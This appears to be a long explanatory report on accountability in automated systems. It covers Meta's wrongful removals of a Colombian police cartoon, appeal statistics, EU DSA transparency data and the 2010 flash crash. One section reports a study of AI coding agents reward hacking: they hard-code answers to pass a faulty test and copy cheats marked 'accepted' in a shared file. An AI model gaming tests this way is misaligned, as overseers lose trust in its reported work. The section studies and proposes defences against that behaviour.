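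A human reviewer may then look at the post. The reviewer can understand the caption and some of the politics, but handles one post at a time and may not know how many copies the company has removed. Whoever decides the user's appeal has much the same information. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports the European Commission's preliminary finding, from October 2025, that users of the two platforms could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence.

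Finally, an outside body may review the decision. It can question the company about every earlier stage, so it has the widest view of anyone in the pipeline, but it examines only a tiny fraction of cases.

### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during widespread protests in Colombia after a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the National Police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with words that Meta, Facebook's owner, translated as "Baton and Kick". Meta removed the comment 16 months later, in January 2022, after it had received three views and no complaints. The main account is the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by a body that Meta set up to review its moderation.

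A human reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon into a bank of images linked to criminal organisations. Meta's software then removed identical images from the platform. It evidently searched old posts as well as new uploads, since this comment had been online for more than a year.

Meta guarded against such mistakes by requiring two reviewers to agree before an image entered a bank of this kind. If each reviewer wrongly condemned 2 per cent of harmless images, and their mistakes were independent, both would condemn only 0.04 per cent of harmless images (0.02 × 0.02). But reviewers with the same training and instructions tend to misread the same images, so a second reviewer can add much less protection than if their mistakes were independent.

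The user appealed, but Meta's reviewer upheld the removal under a different rule, the one against inciting violence. Meta later conceded that both decisions were wrong. The reviewer had looked at the cartoon and chosen not to rely on the reason it was in the bank. This was a clue that the cartoon might not belong there, but it did not prompt anyone to check the bank.

Other users appealed 215 removals of the same cartoon, and Meta's reviewers correctly reversed 210 of them. But each successful appeal restored only one copy and did not correct the decision that had caused all the removals. The cartoon stayed in the bank, so the software could remove the next copy.

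Meta also had a system to detect banked images with many successful appeals, and it alerted an engineering team around the time of the removal. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta still had not reviewed the entry. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for judging content. An alert is of little use if it goes to people who can't decide whether an image breaks the rules and who have no deadline for passing it on.

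After the Board took the case, Meta restored the comment and reversed the remaining removals, along with any penalties on the users' accounts. Meta refused to let the Board publish the total number of removals, arguing that it did not accurately reflect the quality of the system, so the public knows only how many people complained.

The Board recommended that a high rate of successful appeals should trigger a review of the banked image, that Meta should set time limits for these reviews, and that it should publish the banks' error rates for each policy. Meta accepted the first recommendation in part, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023. Some teams were adopting an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals. Suppose the breaker trips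 when at least eight of the first ten appeals succeed. Appeals over the cartoon had a 98 per cent success rate, so they would almost certainly have tripped it. If the software had already removed every old copy, the pause would have come too late to prevent those removals, but Meta could have restored all the copies without waiting for another 200 appeals.

Meta declined to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that a figure for one component could mislead because a later stage may correct an earlier stage's mistake. Meta could address this fair concern by publishing the banks' error rate next to the error rate that remains after appeals. The concern is a weak reason to publish nothing, especially after a case in which the later stages corrected the mistake only for users who complained successfully.

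### Why appeals miss most errors

Even a company that acts on every successful appeal will learn of only some of its mistakes. Suppose users upload 10 million posts and 0.5 per cent break the rules. The classifier catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, and the company removes every flagged post.

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
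| Follows the rules | 99,500 | 9,850,500 | 9,950,000 |
| Total | 144,500 | 9,855,500 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier labels 99 per cent of posts correctly, yet 69 per cent of the posts it removes are harmless, because harmless posts are so common that 1 per cent of them outnumber all the harmful ones.

Suppose that 4 per cent of the users who wrongly lost a post appeal, and all of them win. The company learns of 3,980 errors and misses the other 95,520. If it divides the successful appeals by all removals, it gets an error rate of 2.8 per cent. If 1 per cent of the users who deserved to lose a post also appeal, and all of them lose, 90 per cent of the 4,430 appeals succeed. Neither 2.8 nor 90 per cent is close to the true error rate of 69 per cent, because both depend on who chooses to appeal.

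A random sample avoids this problem. The company picks 1,000 of its removals at random and has careful reviewers judge each one again. About 689 will be wrong. For an error rate p in a sample of n, the usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 2.9 percentage points. The company can therefore estimate that it wrongly removed between roughly 95,000 and 104,000 posts. This assumes that the reviewers are right, but reviewers who follow the same mistaken instructions as their colleagues will confirm the same mistakes.

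To find violations the classifier missed, the company would have to sample the posts left up rather than the posts removed. Only about one in 2,000 of the remaining posts breaks the rules, so a sample of 1,000 has a 60 per cent chance of containing no violations. The company therefore needs a much larger sample, or one weighted towards posts that scored just below the threshold.

A random sample is also poor at finding one bad bank entry. If 300 of the 144,500 removals were copies of one cartoon, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two of them, and the reviewers might not connect them. Grouping appeals by the bank entry that caused the removal would reveal the cluster quickly. A company therefore needs random checks to estimate its error rate and grouped appeals to find the errors its software repeats.

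### What European law makes platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to disclose information about their moderation. A platform that restricts a post must give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated tools. It must also send the details, with personal data removed, to a public database "without undue delay". Platforms must publish regular reports with totals, and those with at least 45 million users in the EU must report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official language.

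Users can also challenge a platform's decisions. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that they may complain to the platform or turn to a certified outside body. The platform must engage with the outside body's process in good faith but is not bound by its decision.

In the 180 days to early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* received 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms. Platforms had made 43 per cent of the decisions entirely by automated means. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves since the law took effect, and the platforms had reversed 30 per cent of them. As in the worked example, this percentage covers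 only the decisions that users chose to contest, so the error rate across all decisions could be much higher or lower.

Outside bodies review far fewer disputes. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed over 1,800 about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the closed cases. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives a higher figure for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. In its 2025 report, User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded proceedings.

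Many of these findings did not involve anyone looking at the post. In disputes over restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to supply the material, it decided 66 per cent on the basis of missing information, and the user won nearly all of those. Another body, ACE, issued more than 7,000 default decisions because it could not review the content. It sided with the user in 59 per cent of the 3,000 cases it could review. The 59 per cent is better evidence of moderation mistakes, because the defaults mainly show that platforms did not hand over what the reviewers needed. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so all have an interest in presenting outside review as useful. They do report the unflattering result that Meta's platforms ended up handling only about 13 per cent of cases as User Rights recommended,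 compared with almost 90 per cent at TikTok.

### Problems with the data

The database and the platforms' reports should describe the same activity, so researchers can check one against the other. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) did this for eight large platforms in the second half of 2025, the first period for which the reports had to follow a standard format. They collected 630 million statements of reasons.

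The platforms' reported totals often differed greatly from those in the database. YouTube reported about 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, but the database held 170,000. X reported 20.9 million such actions, and the database held none. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions prompted by users' notices of illegal content, but the database contained about 1.76 million.

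The information on automation was also inconsistent. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but classified no statements of reasons as fully automated. X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X made practically all of them on the day the content appeared. X's statements reached the database with a median delay of 31 days, and TikTok sent none on 36 days of the half-year. An investigator relying on the database to detect a sudden wave of wrongful removals could have noticed it a month late.

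In the table, precision is the share of removals that were correct, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught. The last row comes from the worked example.

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |
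| Worked example | 99.0% | 31.1% | 90% |

Accuracy is not very informative when violations are rare. In the worked example, a classifier that removed nothing would be 99.5 per cent accurate. YouTube probably calculated its figures for user content and advertisements differently, because taken literally they mean that its system caught fewer than two in every 1,000 violations in user content but almost every violation in advertisements. Facebook's high precision would still mean nearly seven million mistakes if it applied to all of the roughly 172 million actions that the company reported taking on its own initiative under its terms.

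Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country. A classifier could therefore work well in English and badly in Latvian without anyone noticing, because the overall average would barely change.

Trujillo and colleagues can show that two sources disagree, but not which is right or why, and they can't detect an action that a platform left out of both. The reporting forms may be partly to blame. Platforms most often report violations to the database under a catch-all category, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with platforms' own rules and found that the categories overlap and partly concern different subjects. Platforms may therefore choose "other" because nothing else fits, although this conclusion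 rests partly on an automated classifier that agreed only modestly with a human annotator. Poor definitions don't excuse the arithmetic errors that *From Reports to Reality* (2025) found in Instagram's disclosures, where category totals frequently don't match their subtotals.

Even complete and accurate records would not have revealed the Colombian cartoon. Each statement in the database describes a decision without including or identifying the post, so hundreds of removals of one image look like hundreds of unrelated decisions. If platforms gave each statement a code identifying the bank entry behind the removal, researchers could count the removals that came from a single decision without seeing the image.

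The European Commission's first two fines under the DSA were for failures of transparency and risk assessment, not for removing lawful posts by mistake. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the first, imposed in December 2025 for breaches that included an advertising archive researchers could not use reliably. *The European Commission fines and imposes measures on Temu*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, records the second, a €200 million fine on the online marketplace in May 2026. The Commission found that Temu had failed to assess its risks properly and gave it until 28 August to submit a plan to fix this (European Commission, 2026).

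Meta has since had to improve its appeals process. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* announced on 30 November 2026 that the company's promises had become legally binding and that it had four months to carry them out. According to The Brussels Times, users who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files, and they will reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Better explanations from users should help reviewers recognise that several appeals concern the same mistake.

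Three days later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused the company of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. The risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments, even where the company had identified it. Meta can still respond to the findings, and it could be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover if the final decision goes against it.

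### Cheating that spreads through a team of agents

AI agents that share their work can repeat one another's misconduct without anyone having planned it, unlike an image bank, which repeats a decision because its designers built it to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

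Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. In a simplified example, the problem is to write a program that adds two numbers, and one test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program fails this test. A cheating program adds normally but returns 5 when both inputs are 2. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

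When agents built on the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents built on the same model into teams of 4 and 16, with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and "rejected" otherwise. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 per cent cheated.

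A further experiment traced the increase in cheating to one sentence in the team instructions. Its writer said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, but did not ask agents to cheat. Of 68 lone agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents not given it.

Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the shared file, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison alone could mislead, because some problems may tempt more agents to cheat. Vaid therefore planted cheats in the file and changed one feature at a time. With one accepted cheat in the file instead of none, the cheating rate rose from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1.

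Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared file, where other agents could see a method that passed the tests, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there also cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

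The timing of warnings also mattered. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the planted cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if the file already labelled it "accepted".

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label. Where honest agents posted no warnings, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 per cent in the round after the first cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for other agents. Some of this cheating was probably not copied, because in a separate experiment 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, with no cheat to imitate.

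The effect was not universal and did not always last. Agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which they saw an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the others. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference mostly disappeared, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. This suggests the cheating depended mainly on what agents could see at the time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to agents that book hotels or process claims.

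### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

Testing an AI agent alone can correctly measure how it behaves without teammates but miss cheating that spreads through a team's shared file. GPT-5.6 Luna cheats 7 per cent of the time when tested alone, so a company might expect about one cheat from a team of 16. If the agents err independently, the chance that at least one of them cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69 per cent. If the others then see that cheat marked "accepted" in the shared file and 94 per cent of them copy it, the team ends up with about 15 cheats.

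Vaid recommends that tests of new models let agents see other agents' graded work, and that a system mark code as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. For tasks other than programming, a company should likewise test its agents together, with the shared memory, messages and approval rules they will use in practice, and measure results that no individual agent controls. For the travel company, these include tickets per traveller, the total spent on each trip, and whether the hotel dates match the flights.

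Planting errors makes such a test more informative, because the company knows what its system should catch. It might alter one date in the flight agent's output and see whether the hotel agent, the orchestrator or a person catches the error before anyone pays. It should do this in a copy of the system, or with bookings it can cancel. The company should record where the error stopped, how many other agents used the wrong date, and how long it took to reach someone who could fix it. Meta could have tested its image bank this way by adding a harmless picture in a closed trial, generating successful appeals, and timing how long the picture stayed in the bank. The test would have shown whether the engineers' alert led anyone to review the entry.

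### Testing the human reviewers

Many companies rely on a person to approve an agent's riskier actions, but a person who approves everything provides no protection. Planted errors can also test whether the reviewer catches mistakes. Airport security services test their screeners this way, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

Suppose the travel company mixes 50 faulty bookings into a reviewer's queue over several weeks and the reviewer catches 40 of them, an estimated detection rate of 80 per cent. If the reviewer also caught 24 real errors in that time, there were probably about 30 in total (24 ÷ 0.8), and about six reached customers. This calculation works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The company also needs to count how often the reviewer rejects correct bookings, because someone who rejects everything would catch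 every planted error.

Detection will usually get worse as the queue grows. A reviewer with six working hours can spend two minutes on each of 180 bookings. If the agents send 900, the reviewer has only 24 seconds for each. Reid and colleagues warn that human oversight can become saturated before people can intervene. This can easily happen with agents because a company can double their number without hiring another reviewer.

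The company can find a safe limit by planting errors at different workloads. Suppose the reviewer catches 45 of 50 at 150 bookings a day, 40 of 50 at 300, and 25 of 50 at 600. If the company has promised to catch at least 80 per cent, 300 a day looks just acceptable, but 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate as low as 67 per cent. The company should set the limit nearer 150 or run a larger test. Once the queue reaches the limit, further bookings should wait or go to another reviewer. Otherwise the number of bookings the agents make will determine how carefully people check them.

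Reviewers can also learn to recognise planted errors if they all look alike, so the company should base new ones on real incidents and change them regularly. It can't plant kinds of error that nobody has thought of, so it still needs to check a random sample of completed trips, including those that every agent recorded as successful and no customer complained about.

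## Reconstructing what happened: the flash crash of 6 May 2010

After someone notices a harm, an investigator has to find out what happened and in what order. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. Thousands of people and programs were trading at the time, and most of their actions left a record. Yet regulators, prosecutors and economists have reached quite different conclusions about who or what caused the crash.

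### How the market worked

The crash began in the futures market. A futures contract fixes a price now for a trade that will be settled later. The E-mini S&P 500 is a futures contract on an index of 500 large American companies, settled in cash. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 on the day of the crash. A fund that owns shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis and keep the shares. If the shares lose value, the fund gains roughly as much on the futures.

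The E-mini trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), whose computer keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Because buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment, market makers buy from people who want to sell now and sell to people who want to buy a little later, earning the small difference in price. They avoid holding large positions because the price may move against them. High-frequency traders are firms whose computers also buy and sell all day, but act within thousandths of a second. No rule required any firm to do either kind of trading in the E-mini market, so a firm could stop whenever it liked.

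### From 2:32 to 3:08

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash. These federal agencies oversee share trading and futures, respectively. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, they published preliminary findings on 18 May and full findings on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the staff's timeline at length in *The Flash Crash*.

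At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Prices were already unusually volatile and buy orders were thinning. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders in the E-mini had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the E-mini's price steadied and soon began to rise.

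By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors, some of whom had placed standing orders to sell if a price dropped. The exchanges later cancelled trades at the most extreme prices. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives more precise times for some events.

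| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| About 2:42 | The E-mini begins its steep fall, losing nearly 5 per cent in three and a half minutes |
| 2:44:27 | Prices in the futures and share markets come apart |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses the E-mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini starts to recover |
| 2:49 | Shares in Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade for one cent |
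| 2:50 | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini and most shares are close to their earlier prices |

### How the selling fed on itself

On 6 May the fund's program sold an average of about 2,700 E-minis a minute, five times as fast as it would have at the usual trading volume. It was selling a fixed percentage of volume, nine per cent, a method that should keep a big sale from swamping the market. Over the three previous days, about 2.4 million E-minis had changed hands in each 405-minute session, or about 5,900 a minute. At that volume the program would have sold about 530 a minute, and the fund would have needed two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000.

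The rule is flawed because volume measures how often contracts change hands, not how many people want to own them. Suppose fast traders pass 27,000 contracts among themselves in one minute, each buying and reselling within seconds. They end the minute holding no more than they did at the start, and no new buyer has arrived. But the program counts 27,000 contracts of volume and may sell another 2,430 (0.09 × 27,000).

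The program's own sales can also keep it selling. If it counts them as volume, each contract it sells changes hands n times in total within the minute, and nobody else trades, then its sales in the next minute will be 0.09 × n times as large. When n is 5, a thousand sales lead to 450 and then to about 200, and the selling dies out. When n is 12, the factor is 1.08, so sales grow by 8 per cent every minute. The rule is therefore safe only while most of the contracts the program sells soon reach buyers who intend to keep them.

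### Trigger, amplifier and background condition

CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart*, a statement issued the day after the staff findings, that "there was no one culprit". That is probably right, but someone assigning accountability still needs to know what each candidate did. It helps to separate triggers, amplifiers and background conditions. In an avalanche, the trigger may be a skier who sets it off by crossing the slope. The sliding snow is an amplifier because it knocks more snow loose. The weak layer that built up over the winter is a background condition, which was there before the skier came and was harmless until then.

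Each role requires different evidence. A trigger must come before the harm, and investigators should have reason to think the harm would not have started when it did without the trigger. An amplifier must respond to the harm and make it worse, so it may begin later. A background condition should be present before the harm, and investigators will usually find it on other days when nothing went wrong.

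The nervous market was a background condition of this kind. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin compared the crash with 9 August 2011, another stressful day, when the CME handled a then-record number of messages. The E-mini followed a similar path between 2:15 and 3:15 p.m. on both days, but it did not plunge suddenly in 2011. Anxious traders and heavy message traffic were evidently not enough to cause a crash.

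### The fund that was selling

Reuters soon named the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* quotes the firm as saying that its managers quickly reduced their funds' exposure to shares because they had grown worried that Europe's debt crisis would spread to the United States. The firm also said that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day.

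The percentage is correct, but it uses the wrong denominator, because most of the 5.7 million trades were made by traders who held what they bought only briefly. A better comparison is with the gap between how much investors sold to stay out of the market and how much others bought to keep. Kirilenko and colleagues put that gap at 33,944 contracts during the fall. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the same period, roughly equal to the entire shortage of lasting buyers. It also produced the largest change in any trader's daily position that year.

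The timing fits less well, because ten minutes passed between the program's start and the steep fall. The program also still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when trading resumed at 2:45:33, more than it had sold on the way down, yet the price rose. If the sale had been enough to cause the crash by itself, the price should have kept falling. Analysts also disagree about how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, but other researchers with access to the fund's records found that half its orders were designed to sell immediately at the best available price.

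CME Group (2015), which owns the exchange, stated that both its own analysis and the regulators' had cleared the futures market of causing the crash. That is hard to reconcile with the staff's timeline, which begins with a sale of futures, and the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The sale is the best candidate for the trigger because it came first, it was unusually large, and no other event explains as well why the fall began when it did. But it could have triggered the crash only in a market that was already short of buyers.

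### The fast traders

High-frequency traders were easy to blame in 2010, since few people outside finance knew what they did. Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the blame was deserved, using confidential exchange records that identified the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May.

The researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how each had traded. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash, finished those days holding on average no more than 5 per cent of what it had traded, and kept its holdings close to their closing level during each day. They called the 16 busiest intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. Because the sorting used only the earlier days, a firm that panicked on 6 May stayed in its group and in the results.

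The intermediaries could absorb very little of what the fund was selling. High Frequency Traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and Market Makers never held more than 1,500, so their combined holdings stayed below 6,000. At 2,700 contracts a minute, the program would have sold that many in a little over two minutes. Most of the excess went to other accounts, many of which were probably buying futures and selling shares at the same time.

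To see whether behaviour changed during the fall, Kirilenko and colleagues estimated an equation for each group, second by second:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + Σβᵢ Δpₜ₋ᵢ + εₜ

Here y is the number of contracts the group holds, p is the price, Δ means the change since the second before, and the sum covers the current second and the previous 20. The coefficient δ measures how fast the group reduces its holdings, the βs measure how its trading relates to price changes, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. They then added a second set of coefficients that applied only during the fall. If a group had traded as usual, these extra coefficients should be close to zero. For High Frequency Traders, all but one were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For Market Makers, several were not, so the slower firms were the ones that changed how they traded.

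Unchanged behaviour can still do harm when conditions change, so this finding does not clear the fast traders of responsibility. On ordinary days they already tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts while prices fell considerably further. The equation cannot show how much of that drop they caused, because prices and holdings affect each other, and Kirilenko and colleagues decline to draw causal conclusions from it.

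Aldrich and colleagues simulated the same mechanism with two high-frequency traders and a third trader who represents everyone else. When the third trader leaves, the price can collapse temporarily without any news. A crash becomes more likely as fast traders who accept other people's offers outnumber slower investors. The simulation shows that this explanation is internally consistent, but it can't establish that the crash happened this way.

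The evidence indicates that the fast traders amplified the fall but did not start it. Their trading raised the volume that the program was following, and they sold when they could not hold any more contracts. The official report's description of the futures market relied partly on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper, whose authors worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The report and the paper therefore don't independently confirm each other.

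### The links between markets

Selling futures in Chicago affects share prices in New York because of arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or a close substitute, where it is expensive. SPY is a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500 and trades like a share, so its price should move in step with the E-mini. When the program pushed the E-mini down, arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold SPY. This spread the selling across many more buyers but also carried the fall into the share market.

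In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) propose that the crash became so severe because arbitrage broke down, so a large seller in one market could reach only the buyers in that market. Yueshen's summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, reports that the shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were also the first to crash. At the worst moment, sellers were offering E-minis at more than 1 per cent below what buyers of SPY would pay, a gap that fast traders could normally exploit for a riskless profit.

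The breakdown happened at about 2:44:27, a minute before the E-mini's pause but more than two minutes after the steep fall had started. It therefore can't have set off the fall in futures, but it could have deepened it, and it came before the most extreme prices in individual shares, so it was an amplifier. The fragmentation of share trading across a dozen exchanges was a background condition. A study summarised in the CFA Institute's *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash* found that measures of this fragmentation help to explain the extreme price moves.

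It is less clear why arbitrage stopped. Aldrich and colleagues checked how quickly orders for SPY on Nasdaq followed price changes in Chicago. Until the pause, they followed within seven or eight thousandths of a second, as usual, so a failed cable or an overloaded network is unlikely to explain the initial breakdown. Aldrich and colleagues conjecture that arbitrageurs had bought so many E-minis and sold so much SPY during the one-way fall that they reached the limits set by the firms that guaranteed their trades. Menkveld and Yueshen call their own evidence "suggestive", which is fair because the theory rests mainly on the order of events on a single afternoon.

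They also calculated that the breakdown cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4 to 5.6 per cent of its $4.1 billion sale. The fund, which probably triggered the crash, was also one of its largest victims. It lost this much because most of its sales took place in the minutes after arbitrage failed, when E-minis were cheaper than they should have been.

### The five-second pause

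The CME's safeguard monitors stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If a chain of them would lower the E-mini's price by more than six index points, the software halts trading for five seconds. During the halt, people can submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. Trading then restarts with an auction, as it does every morning.

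There is a good argument that the halt ended the fall. Selling at its average rate, the program would have used up the remaining buy orders, for 1,050 contracts, in about 23 seconds. During the halt, buyers could add orders while nobody could sell into the existing ones, and the price began to recover as soon as trading resumed.

Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. They found that reports of SPY trades had been reaching the market later and later since about the time the fall started. Shortly after the halt, the delay reached 90 seconds, the point at which reports were labelled as late. Traders who had withdrawn because they distrusted the data may have come back when they could tell which prices were stale. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary and tenuous, and they accept that the halt may have been necessary for the data to recover. There is only one crash to examine,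 and the two possible remedies came almost together, so we can't tell from the order of events which one worked.

The halt also covered only the E-mini. More than three minutes after it ended, Accenture shares traded for a cent. Later trading-halt rules addressed this gap in protection.

### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

Almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' house in London. The cases against him began with a tip from a whistleblower, according to Hagens Berman, the whistleblower's law firm.

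The CFTC (2015) accused Sarao of spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. It alleged that he had adapted a commonly used trading program to place four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices and move them with the market, keeping them at least three or four price levels away from the best offer. At that distance, other traders could see the orders but were unlikely to buy from them. A trader who saw so many contracts for sale might expect the price to fall and sell first, and Sarao could profit from the movement.

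On 6 May Sarao had allegedly run this program for more than two hours up to the crash, putting nearly $200 million of pressure on the price. The CFTC said that he had contributed to an imbalance in the order book, which in turn had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. This is a weaker claim than saying that he caused it.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC (2016) announced that in the civil case he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, and accepted a permanent trading ban and more than $38 million in penalties. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that the judge gave him a year of home detention, crediting him with accepting responsibility, agreeing to forfeit almost $13 million and helping the government to understand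 other cases of the same crime. Prosecutors had begun with 22 counts that carried up to 380 years, but they asked the judge not to send him back to prison after the four months he had spent in a London jail. They cited his diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome and his prompt confession.

Sarao's guilty plea is strong evidence that he manipulated the market but poor evidence of his role in the crash. He knew no more than anyone else about how thousands of other traders reacted, and a defendant hoping for leniency has little reason to dispute the role attributed to him.

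Aldrich and colleagues tested the causal claim by using 34 days of order book data to measure how the price moved in the five seconds after sell orders outnumbered buy orders at various distances from the best price. Adding 2,400 contracts where Sarao usually placed them lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of 1 per cent). Even if this effect had recurred every five seconds for two hours, it would have come to about 19 basis points (1,440 × 0.0135), or nearer 30 if his orders were worth the full $200 million. The E-mini fell by about 500. The relationship was statistically significant only when the sample included the day of the crash, as one would expect if Sarao happened to be spoofing heavily on a day when prices collapsed for other reasons.

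The CFTC alleged that he used the program on more than 400 trading days between 2010 and 2015. Aldrich and colleagues found similar imbalances on several days shortly before 6 May, but no comparable crash followed on any of them.

None of this rules out Sarao as a cause. An average over 34 days may be a poor guide to a market on the edge of collapse, where a small action can have a large effect. Some trading programs may have been monitoring that part of the order book and withdrawn in response to his orders. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can disprove this after the event. They add that in such a market any of millions of actions might have triggered the crash, and that Sarao could not have foreseen that his would. On the evidence, he was at most a minor background condition, and the crash would probably have happened without him. He is the only person in this account who went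 to jail, but that was for breaking a rule, which he would have broken whether or not the market crashed.

### What the investigators lacked

Each group of researchers had data on a different part of the market. Kirilenko and colleagues knew which account made every trade but had no data on unfilled orders, so they couldn't see the ones Sarao cancelled. Aldrich and colleagues could see orders, including cancelled ones, at the ten buy and ten sell prices nearest the market, but not who had placed them. Nobody outside the trading firms had their programs' instructions, which would have shown directly whether a program was built to withdraw when sell orders piled up.

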